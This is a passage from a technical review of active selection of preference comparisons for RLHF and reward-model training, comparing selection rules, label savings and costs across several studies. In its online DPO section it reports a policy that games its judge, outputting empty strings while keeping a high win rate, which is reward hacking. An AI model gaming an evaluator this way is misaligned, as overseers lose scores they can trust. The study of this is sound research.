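Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, as the policy and never trained it. Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm chose two of them to label. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that took Nano's frozen features as input. To measure progress, they used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and estimated how often a labeler would prefer it to an ordinary Nano response.

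A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons simulated the labeler. It sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and on average it would give the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another more often than that, though on different material, so the simulated labels were at least not unrealistically consistent.

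Passive exploration needed 30,000 labels to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Part of this gain could have come from having 100 candidates to choose from. To check, Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried Boltzmann exploration, which draws two of the 100 candidates, favoring those that a single reward model scores highly. Among the rules they tried that ignore uncertainty, Boltzmann exploration did best, but double Thompson sampling beat it by a wide margin. For one example prompt, the simulated labeler slightly preferred one response to another, and both methods underrated the better response at some point. The ensemble's margin of error still allowed for that response to be better, and double Thompson sampling eventually corrected the mistake, while Boltzmann exploration still had it wrong after 40,000 labels.

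Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that didn't help identify the best responses, as with C and D above.

With a fixed policy, better labels can only improve the choice among responses that the policy already produces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, therefore updated the policy along with the reward model. They also point out that the right rule depends on who does the labelling. A chatbot's users have to read both responses, so both should be good, and double Thompson sampling suits that case. Paid labelers can judge a bad response if the answer is informative. For them, Liu, Chen and colleagues choose the first response by Thompson sampling, and as the second they take the response whose comparison with the first has the largest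 variance. (In the example, this selects A and B.)

Double Thompson sampling gave the simulated users the best responses, but the trained policy improved faster with the mixed rule and with a rule based on uncertainty alone. This reverses part of the earlier result. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the policy having little contrast to train on when two responses are of similarly high quality.

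Their policies had 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and learned to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model supplying the labels. The full method matched passive online training using a fifth to a half as many labels. Both selection and training the policy on extra comparisons labelled by the ensemble contributed to this saving. Policy size also mattered. An older active method that they reproduced saved many labels with the 1-billion-parameter policy, but with the largest policy it did about as well as passive training.

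The experiments by Das and colleagues are smaller. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the judge. A reward model trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On dialogue, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2,000 labels for each method, the policy based on APO's choices beat the one based on random choices on about 60% of prompts. However, the dialogue pool favoured active selection, because Das and colleagues raised the share of near-ties to 56%, from 43% in the source data, and they expected random selection to do badly on such a mixture.

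### Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

Asghari and colleagues ran the loop on a much larger scale in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics, science and other subjects. For each prompt the policy generated sixteen candidates, drawing every token at random from the five most likely so that the candidates would differ. The researchers then used the hundred-member epistemic neural network described earlier to select the pair with the largest variance in choice probability. After every 64 labels they updated the reward model and the policy, and the new policy generated the next batch of candidates. They used the ensemble only to choose comparisons and trained the policy on an ordinary reward estimate.

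All the preference labels in the experiment came from a simulated labeler, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues also used this model to calculate the win rate, which is its average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

The baseline, offline RLHF, collects all its labels on the starting policy's responses, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the policy. The active method used fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

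This saving in labels didn't require generating more text. The active method generates 32 responses per label, sixteen for the labelled prompt and sixteen for another prompt that it uses only to train the policy, or 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. Offline RLHF generates two responses for each label and two for each prompt in policy training, or about 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels.

Asghari and colleagues use infomax in this system, although several of them found in 2024 that it performs worse than double Thompson sampling. They don't compare the two rules here. The change fits the results of Liu, Chen and colleagues, who found that uncertainty alone was the better of the two guides when the policy was also learning. A policy that keeps improving should also produce fewer responses like C and D, so infomax would have fewer chances to waste a label.

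### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The active method differs from offline RLHF in more than its choice of comparisons. Asghari and colleagues also ran an intermediate version, online RLHF, which shares most of the active method's features but chooses pairs to label at random.

| | Offline RLHF | Online RLHF | Active method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the labelled responses | Starting policy | Current policy | Current policy |
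| Candidates per labelled prompt | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Pair sent to the labeler | The only pair | Random | Largest variance |
| Pairs that train the policy | Random | Labelled pair; highest and lowest scores | Labelled pair; highest and lowest scores |
| Positive term in each training signal | No | Yes | Yes |

The positive term solved a problem with online training. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. A developer can keep an earlier version of the policy or slow the training down, but both remedies gave a worse final policy in these experiments. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to encourage a response:

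$$\text{signal}(y) = P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

If the reward model gives y a 70% chance against y′, the signals without the nudge are 0.2 for y and −0.2 for y′. With ε at 0.05, they would be 0.25 and −0.15. Asghari and colleagues don't give the value they used, and they say they didn't intend to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results. They show that the nudge works but don't establish why. One plausible reason is that making a sampled response less likely makes others more likely, including strange ones the policy has never tried, and the nudge weakens this effect.

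Updating online can correct errors that a variance rule would miss. In the earlier example about answer length, all five reward models kept rewarding extra words after length had stopped helping. Suppose the policy drifts towards long answers and generates one of 500 words and one of 550. The models give the longer answer a 71% to 75% chance of being preferred, when the true figure is 50%. Because the models nearly agree, infomax is unlikely to choose this pair. But once the policy writes mostly long answers, even random pairs contain them, and the labels begin to correct the mistake. Offline RLHF never collects those labels, because the starting policy rarely writes such answers.

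The effect of uncertainty therefore has to be estimated from the gap between online RLHF and the active method. Asghari and colleagues plot win rates for both, but they don't state how many labels online RLHF needs to match either the active method or the baseline. The Weekly Salt, a research newsletter, reviewed the paper in *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* and interpreted the results as showing that plain online RLHF helps but doesn't close the gap. So choosing comparisons by uncertainty seems to help, but there is no published figure for how much. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a two- to fivefold saving when both methods were online. If uncertainty contributed about as much here, the other changes would account for a further factor of two to five. That is only a rough guess, since the models, tasks and training methods were different.

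Asghari and colleagues also tested periodic RLHF, which retrains both models from their starting points after every 400 batches and uses the new policy to generate the next responses. Periodic RLHF can't help explain the result at 20,000 labels because its first retraining comes after 25,600. Until then, it collects comparisons from the starting policy, just as offline RLHF does.

Even an exact figure for the gap between online RLHF and the active method might not measure only the value of better labels, because the labelled pair also trains the policy directly. Infomax tends to choose two responses that differ in substance, and these may provide a stronger training signal than a random pair, whichever response the labeller prefers. A version that chose pairs for labelling by variance but trained the policy on random pairs would separate the two effects. The active method also replaced the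 usual linear reward head with a small neural network, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since Asghari and colleagues found that the same change did not help the other methods.

They don't mention repeating any runs either, so it isn't clear how much the curves would shift with a different random seed. A tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the two online methods could be more sensitive to the seed.

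The saving may also be smaller with human labelers. The simulator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which the reward model also assumes, while people's errors can be systematic. The simulation also counts every label equally, though some pairs take people longer to compare. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks why the US government issued Executive Order 6102, which restricted private ownership of gold. The pair with the smallest variance consists of two nearly identical sentences, while the pair with the largest consists of two answers several paragraphs long that give different reasons. A person would need much longer to compare the long answers, so if this example is typical, a tenfold saving in labels would mean a smaller saving in labelers' time.

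### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method will match, with one million labels, what offline RLHF would achieve with a billion. They didn't run anything close to this. They fitted the same kind of curve to the win rate w of each method after n labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The win rate is 50% at n = a, and b sets how quickly it then approaches 100%. Let b₁ be the fitted value of b for the active method and b₀ the value for offline RLHF. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to n raised to the power b₁/b₀ − 1. The ratio b₁/b₀ has to be about 2.2 for the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about seventyfold, and if it were 1, the saving would stay at tenfold. The projected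 saving is therefore very sensitive to errors in the fitted values of b. The thousandfold figure also assumes that the offline curve holds up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment.

The formula assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which is doubtful. Some prompts have one short correct answer. If the starting policy and the trained policy both give it, the simulator's preference is 50%, and more training can't raise it. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the win rate couldn't exceed 95%. In the 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, every curve did seem to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If offline RLHF leveled off below the active method, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless.

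The Weekly Salt similarly treats the improvement within the simulator as solid, and the thousandfold figure as an extrapolation that may not hold for real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

### Guarantees on the number of labels

Das and colleagues make the strong assumption that the true reward is linear in known features. They then prove that APO's shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as 1/√T with T labels, and they construct a case in which random selection does much worse.

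A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 prompts with two responses each. For 9,999 prompts, the responses differ only in one feature. For the remaining prompt, they differ mostly in a second feature, and in the first feature they differ in the opposite direction. Labeling 100 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing that one prompt. If it is missed, the reward model learns only about the first feature and gets that prompt wrong. APO labels it within its first two choices, because labeling one of the other 9,999 prompts makes the rest of them less informative.

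This is a weakness of random selection, but it looks larger than it is because Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt. Random selection fails on only one prompt in 10,000, so the average quality of the policy's responses would hardly change. The case for active selection is stronger where rare prompts are very important, as they might be in medicine.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to rules like APO's because they consider only how wide the margin of error is. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.25 ± 0.75 for another. APO would label the first pair, which has the wider margin. But its whole range lies above zero, so the reward model already knows which response is better. For the second pair it doesn't. Zhao and Jun therefore subtract the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error:

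$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = D - |\hat m|$$

Here D is the margin of error and m̂ is the estimated difference. The first pair gets −1 and the second gets 0.5, so labelers see the second.

They compare the two approaches in a simple case with d features, where each pair depends on a different feature. The true difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width alone needs d/ε² labels to get every pair right, while their rule needs d + 1/ε². With 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, the width rule needs 100,000 labels and theirs needs 1,100. The width rule uses more because it keeps labeling pairs whose order is already clear.

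Zhao and Jun's main guarantee belongs to a more elaborate algorithm, which puts every pair in a fixed set in the right order with a chosen probability. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\; \frac{z^{\top} H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2}$$

where z is the feature difference for a pair, θ* holds the true reward weights, λ is the share of labels that each pair receives, and H(λ) is the average information per label. The numerator measures how uncertain the reward difference is, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. The hardest pair sets the cost, and if its true difference halves, it needs about four times as many labels. According to Zhao and Jun, earlier guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case, so they gave the same bound for easy and hard sets of pairs.

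They also prove a lower bound for any method that is reliable on all problems of this kind. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ρ* is at most about 2.8 times this bound if true reward differences are no larger than 3 points, and about 19 times if they are no larger than 5. This factor grows exponentially with the reward range. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* describes a similar problem in online RLHF, where the guarantees for all earlier algorithms grew exponentially with the reward range. The problem is worst for lopsided comparisons, such as a right answer against a wrong one, because each label contains little information. The paper presents an algorithm whose label requirement grows only polynomially with the range, and reports that it also needed fewer labels in experiments.

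None of this gives a developer a usable estimate of how many labels to buy. Zhao and Jun's algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that, by their formula, takes more than 20 billion labels for a reward model with 4,096 features. At the end, the algorithm must also collect a fresh label for every comparison it chose, because the proof doesn't allow the choice of comparisons to depend on the labels that train the final model. The simpler rule based on remaining uncertainty avoids both requirements, but the general guarantee doesn't cover it.

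It is also unclear whether a developer should want every pair in the right order. If ε in the simple case were 0.01, labelers would choose the better response 50.25% of the time, and settling the pair would take about 10,000 labels. Yet a policy that chose the wrong response would lose only a hundredth of a point. Zhao and Jun defend this goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all responses well, including those below the best, but they leave open how much the extra accuracy improves the policy trained on it.

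## When random selection does as well

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty has a mixed record. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and requested labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. To test whether this helped, they also ran the system with randomly chosen pairs, keeping everything else the same, including the ensemble. In this test, they generated the labels from each task's true reward, using 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per game.

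They report that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. They don't name those tasks in the text, and the evidence is a set of learning curves averaged over three to five runs, so small differences could be due to chance. Clarke (2019) tried to explain the result in a master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, and describes the curves as showing improvement on some tasks, no significant difference on others, and harm on still others.

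In the same set of tests, the timing of the labels had a clearer effect. Agents did badly when Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but never to score, so they played endless rallies.

Several of the same researchers later stopped using ensemble disagreement to choose clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) picked clips at random because using the ensemble's estimates had worked no better than random choice and had slowed the reward model's updates.

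### When the choice of comparison matters

Clarke began with CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. He tried four selection rules and two ways of estimating uncertainty, and none significantly beat random selection. The estimates did help when he added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50. Random selection then wasted many labels on the copies, while selection by uncertainty did about as well as before. But the reward model needed only about 30 labels to solve CartPole. The uncertainty estimates were still poor after so few labels, and by the time they might have improved, the model had little left to learn.

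Selection did help in a harder task, where an agent on a four-by-four grid had to reach a goal and avoid a square of lava. In about 95% of the clips from an untrained agent, it reached neither. A random pair had about a 10% chance of including an informative clip, and ten random pairs had about a 64% chance, so a rule that could recognise such a clip had an advantage. If only one clip in a thousand were informative, ten pairs would include one only about 2% of the time, and the rule would usually have nothing useful to choose.

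Selection also worked worse in both tasks when Clarke chose ten pairs at a time than when he retrained the reward model after every label. The ten most uncertain pairs may all be uncertain for the same reason, in which case one label would settle most of them.

These are toy tasks, and Clarke averaged the lava results over only three runs, but a larger simulation gave similar results. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) varied the number of random labels that the reward models received before selection began, using recorded behaviour from a simulated running robot. With 50 initial labels, choosing by disagreement scored 41.6 and random choice scored 34.2. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial labels, probably because the ensemble had too little data to estimate its uncertainty. It was also smaller with 100, probably because those labels were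 nearly enough to train a good reward model on their own.

Developers can also get more from each label by changing how much behaviour each question covers. In simulated control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) compared random selection with choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. Choosing uncertain pairs helped modestly, but clip length mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had likewise found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, although people took longer to judge them.

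### Online DPO with modern language models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model with online DPO, which collects comparisons of the current policy's responses and trains the policy on them directly. The three tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each.

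Their selection rule works in two steps. It first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated from M sampled responses as

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(y_m\mid x)$$

From those prompts, it takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. DPO computes this reward from the policy itself, as β log(π/π_ref), so the rule needs no separate reward model.

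Neither step measures a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Entropy is high whenever there are many acceptable answers, as with a request for a poem, even if the policy would learn nothing from more labels. As written, the formula also sums entropy over every token in a response, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. A 300-token answer averaging 0.5 per token scores 150, while a 20-token answer averaging 1.5 scores 30.

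The second step selects pairs that the policy already separates confidently. DPO scales each update by the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the response the judge rejected. With a reward difference of 3, that probability is 5% if the judge agrees with the policy and 95% if the judge disagrees. Labels on these pairs are therefore very useful when the policy is wrong, and of little use otherwise.

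Six automated judges supplied the labels. Three were reward models: the weak DeBERTa, the strong 8-billion-parameter Skywork, and Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety. The other three were different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's, and the change in the policy's average accuracy on standard benchmarks. They ran each combination with three random seeds. The table shows selected results, with win rates in per cent and accuracy changes in percentage points.

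| Task, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
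| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 reported combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds, so it's safer to conclude that active selection brought no consistent gain than that random selection is better.

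A policy can also have a high win rate when its responses are useless. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response was initially 206 characters long, but after 500 steps the policy returned an empty string for all sixteen test prompts. Its win rate was still above 70%. This is extreme overoptimization, and it's why the benchmark scores are needed as a check on the win rate.

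Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help prevent such collapses, as it seemed to when they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness, but the evidence is thin. With the Beaver judge, random selection's average loss of 9.55 points and its spread across seeds are about what would result if one run lost nearly 30 points and the other two lost almost nothing. If one of the six runs were to collapse regardless of method, it would be one of the three random-selection runs half the time. Gemma-2B also collapsed under both methods when trained on instruction following with the Skywork judge, and Llama-3.2-3B seems to have collapsed only under active selection in one of the other combinations.

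Active selection took 181 seconds of computation per cycle of selection and training, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. If a cycle collected 64 labels and a person took two minutes over each, labeling would take more than two hours, and active selection would add about 2% to the total time. The overhead also depends on the selection rule. Reading a shared-backbone ensemble takes much less computation, but even a fast rule is only worth using if it improves the policy.

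Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already have most of the knowledge they need, so preference training mainly adjusts their style and almost any sample of their responses will do. That fits an earlier result from Liu, Chen and colleagues, in which an older active method lost its advantage as the policy grew. But Oh and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, and a poor selection rule would have produced the same results. They acknowledge that they tried only one rule and that much larger models might behave differently.

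### Choosing pairs with a large quality gap

Melikidze and colleagues used a reward model's epistemic uncertainty, estimated with an epistemic neural network, and compared several selection rules on the same prompts. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and generated responses to each with 30 open-weight models from 12 families. Each rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judged which was better by scoring both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Melikidze and colleagues then used the finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, an ordinary reward model.

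They introduced two rules that look for pairs in which one response is much better than the other:

- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random member of the ensemble and takes the response it scores highest, then draws another and takes the response it scores lowest.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest distance between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound.

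In the earlier example with four responses, infomax sends the two poor ones, C and D, to the labelers, and double Thompson sampling almost always sends the two good ones, A and B. DRTS always sends one good response and one poor one, most often B and D. DeltaUCB also sends B and D. With bounds one standard deviation from the mean, B's upper bound is 3.96 and D's lower bound is −4.36, and the gap of 8.32 between them is the largest for any pair.

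The table compares these rules with others. The policy column gives the average gain over the starting policy on four benchmarks, and the reward-model column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the policy column and below 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
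| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax (largest uncertainty) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Judge's best and worst of 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing response pairs by uncertainty alone trained a worse policy than choosing them at random, and both rules that look for a quality gap did far better than either. DPO teaches the policy to favour one response over the other, so the policy learns little from two poor responses like C and D. Two good responses aren't much help either, because the judge's choice between them may be close to arbitrary. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling often paired two good responses.

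Uncertainty doesn't seem to be responsible for most of the gain. Taking the judge's best and worst responses gained 0.111 without any uncertainty estimate. The Qwen rule doesn't need a judge either. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes the larger model's answer is better, a method also used to train the open model Olmo 3. This rule had the largest gain of all with DPO. The ensemble probably helps mainly by predicting which responses are good and which are poor, without needing a judge to score all 30. Its uncertainty adds some variety to the choices, which may explain why DRTS did slightly better than the judge's own extremes.

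More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection in the average score comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. DRTS gained 0.055 on mathematics, compared with 0.024 for random selection. DeltaUCB did no better than random selection on following precise instructions.

The ranking changed when the labels were used to train a reward model. DeltaUCB came first, Infomax was about level with random selection, and the Qwen rule, which was best for the policy, came last by a wide margin. A reward model has to score many kinds of responses, and comparisons between the same two models cover only a narrow range. Melikidze and colleagues think variety matters more here than a large gap, which would explain why random selection does well.

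The main claim for active selection with DRTS or DeltaUCB is that it can match or beat earlier methods with a sixth of the labels. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either method did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. Random selection also did much better when either of two related algorithms replaced DPO, although only with large datasets. The sixfold saving therefore depends on the algorithm used to train the policy.

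### Why the studies disagree

The table sets these experiments beside Google DeepMind's, in which active selection did well.

| Study | What the labelled pairs train | Candidates | Judge | Cost measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues | Reward model | Clips from the current policy | True task reward | Labels, with an estimate of wages and computing |
| Oh and colleagues | Policy | Responses from the current policy | Reward models and GPT-5 | Computing time |
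| Melikidze and colleagues | Policy or reward model, separately | Responses from 30 models | Large language model | Labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model and policy, together | 16 responses from the current policy | Simulated human | Labels |

All four studies compare active selection with random pairs, but Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold saving against offline RLHF. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing that figure with results measured against a stronger baseline.

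What the labels are used to train probably explains more of the difference in results. Infomax was among the worst selection rules for the policies Melikidze and colleagues trained, yet Asghari and colleagues chose it for their system. In that system, the policy also learns from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, so it gets pairs with a large quality gap even though the labelers don't see such pairs. With plain DPO, the policy learns only from the labeled pairs, and a pair that is informative for a reward model can be a poor training example for a policy.

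How well a selection rule does also depends on how the reward model is tested. Double Thompson sampling did best when Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model to find the best of 100 responses. It was among the worst when Melikidze and colleagues tested how well their reward models recognised good answers on a fixed benchmark. The method concentrates its labels on the strongest candidates, which suits finding the best response better than recognising good answers on a benchmark.

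The candidate responses also limit how much any selection rule can achieve. Responses from a single policy may be so alike that one pair is about as good as another, whereas 30 models of very different sizes produce both excellent and dreadful answers. A good rule can gain more from such a mixture, but a bad one can also go wrong in more ways.

Even when uncertainty-based selection clearly beats random selection, uncertainty may have little to do with it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the prompts on which judges disagree may simply be longer or harder. It proposes comparing them with prompts that have the same distribution of initial scores but were chosen without regard to disagreement. Its own pilot included only the random comparison, and the other experiments here also lack the matched control.

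### How the price of a label changes the answer

Christiano and colleagues already doubted that reducing the number of labels further was worth much. Training an agent to play an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of labels would have saved about $18, and a selection method that raised the computing cost by three quarters would have used up that saving.

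AI judges bring back that situation for language models. Melikidze and colleagues' method saves labels but generates 30 responses per prompt, and they say plainly that the gain is in annotation and not in generation. With 10,000 prompts, it generates 300,000 responses and has 20,000 of them judged. Random selection with 60,000 prompts generates and judges 120,000. If generating a response costs g and judging one costs j, the active method is cheaper when

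$$300{,}000\,g + 20{,}000\,j < 120{,}000\,(g+j), \qquad \text{that is, } j > 1.8\,g$$

The next table shows the totals in units of g, leaving out the cost of training.

| Cost of judging a response | Random, 60,000 pairs | Active, 10,000 pairs | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as generating it | 240,000 | 320,000 | None; a third dearer |
| 10 times as much | 1.32 million | 0.5 million | 2.6-fold |
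| 1,000 times as much | 120 million | 20.3 million | 5.9-fold |

An AI judge could easily fall near the top of this table, especially if it's no larger than the models that write the responses. The sixfold saving in labels then no longer shows up in the total cost. Melikidze and colleagues' experiments cost even more, because they had every response judged in advance to compare the rules. Generating fewer candidates would help, and they suggest predicting which models are worth using before generating anything.

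Choosing which responses to label also matters less when labels are cheap. A developer who can afford to have all 30 responses judged can pair the best with the worst directly, without an ensemble.

When a specialist spends ten minutes checking a medical or legal answer, the cost of generating candidates hardly matters, as in the bottom rows of the table. Melikidze and colleagues recommend their method for expert subjects like these and for less common languages, but a language model supplied all their labels, so they haven't shown that the saving holds with experts. A project that can afford only a few dozen expert labels may also spend most of them before the ensemble's estimates are good enough to guide the choice.

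## Sending uncertain cases to a better judge during training

During policy training, a developer can send responses the reward model is uncertain about to a better judge and use its answers in the same update. This corrects the reward immediately. An uncertainty penalty also acts immediately but does not correct the reward model's errors, and a new label usually helps the policy only after the developer has retrained the reward model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Georgia Tech and Amazon. A reward model decides most comparisons, and DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before it answers, decides the uncertain ones.

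### From an uncertain pair to a training signal

The pairwise reward model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the difference between the responses' rewards, which avoids the zero-point problem. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human comparisons, showing it each pair in both orders.

The uncertainty estimate measures how far a pair lies from those comparisons:

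$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

Here φ describes the pair, pᵢ is the predicted probability for training pair i, and λ and τ are constants. The formula resembles the one Das and colleagues used to choose comparisons, but φ consists of 4,096 random cosine functions of the network's last layer. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so an extreme value of a familiar feature changes the pattern in φ instead of scaling it up. Extreme values therefore count as unfamiliar, which they often don't in the simpler last-layer method. A pair close to plenty of training data has a u near 1.

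A training step then works as follows:

1. The policy generates four responses to a prompt, which form six pairs.
2. The reward model estimates the reward difference and u for each pair. It divides the raw difference by u, so unfamiliar pairs already count for less.
3. If u is at or below a threshold, the system keeps that difference. If u is above it, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses and picks a winner or declares a tie.
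4. A win counts as a difference of 2, a loss as −2 and a tie as 0. (Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 2 means an 88% chance of being preferred.)
5. Each response's advantage is its average difference from the other three.

Suppose the reward model scores a bloated answer 1.5 points above each of three equally good short ones. The bloated answer's advantage is 1.5 and each short answer's is −0.5. If all three uncertain pairs go to the judge and it prefers the short answer every time, the bloated answer's advantage falls to −2 and each short answer's rises to 0.67. In the example from Pan and colleagues, training still discouraged the helpful answer after the inflated reward was shrunk, but a judge can make training encourage that answer instead.

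The judge's verdict affects only the current update. The reward model doesn't learn from it, so the system has to call the judge again when a similar pair appears. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judged pairs to the reward model's training data, which would make the method a form of active selection.

### Uncertain pairs compared with random ones

To check whether the uncertainty estimate was useful, Xu and colleagues also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore differences in style.

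| Benchmark | Share of pairs judged | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
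| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

When about a quarter of the RewardBench pairs were sent to the judge, choosing them by uncertainty achieved two thirds of the gain from judging every pair, while choosing them at random achieved less than a fifth. On safety, however, random choice did slightly better at the two highest call rates, where the largest gap was 91.6% to 90.0%.

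The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones. On RewardBench, judging 719 uncertain pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as judging 1,270 random pairs. Sending uncertain pairs therefore leads sending random ones by 1.5 points for the same running time, compared with 2.4 points for the same number of calls.

The effect on the trained policy was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained another copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 19,456 prompts. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

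| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy, before training | 24.5 | 22.3 | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1 | 25.4 | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.65 |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5 | 25.7 | 7.71 |
| 9.0%, uncertain | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.63 |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7 | 25.1 | 7.41 |
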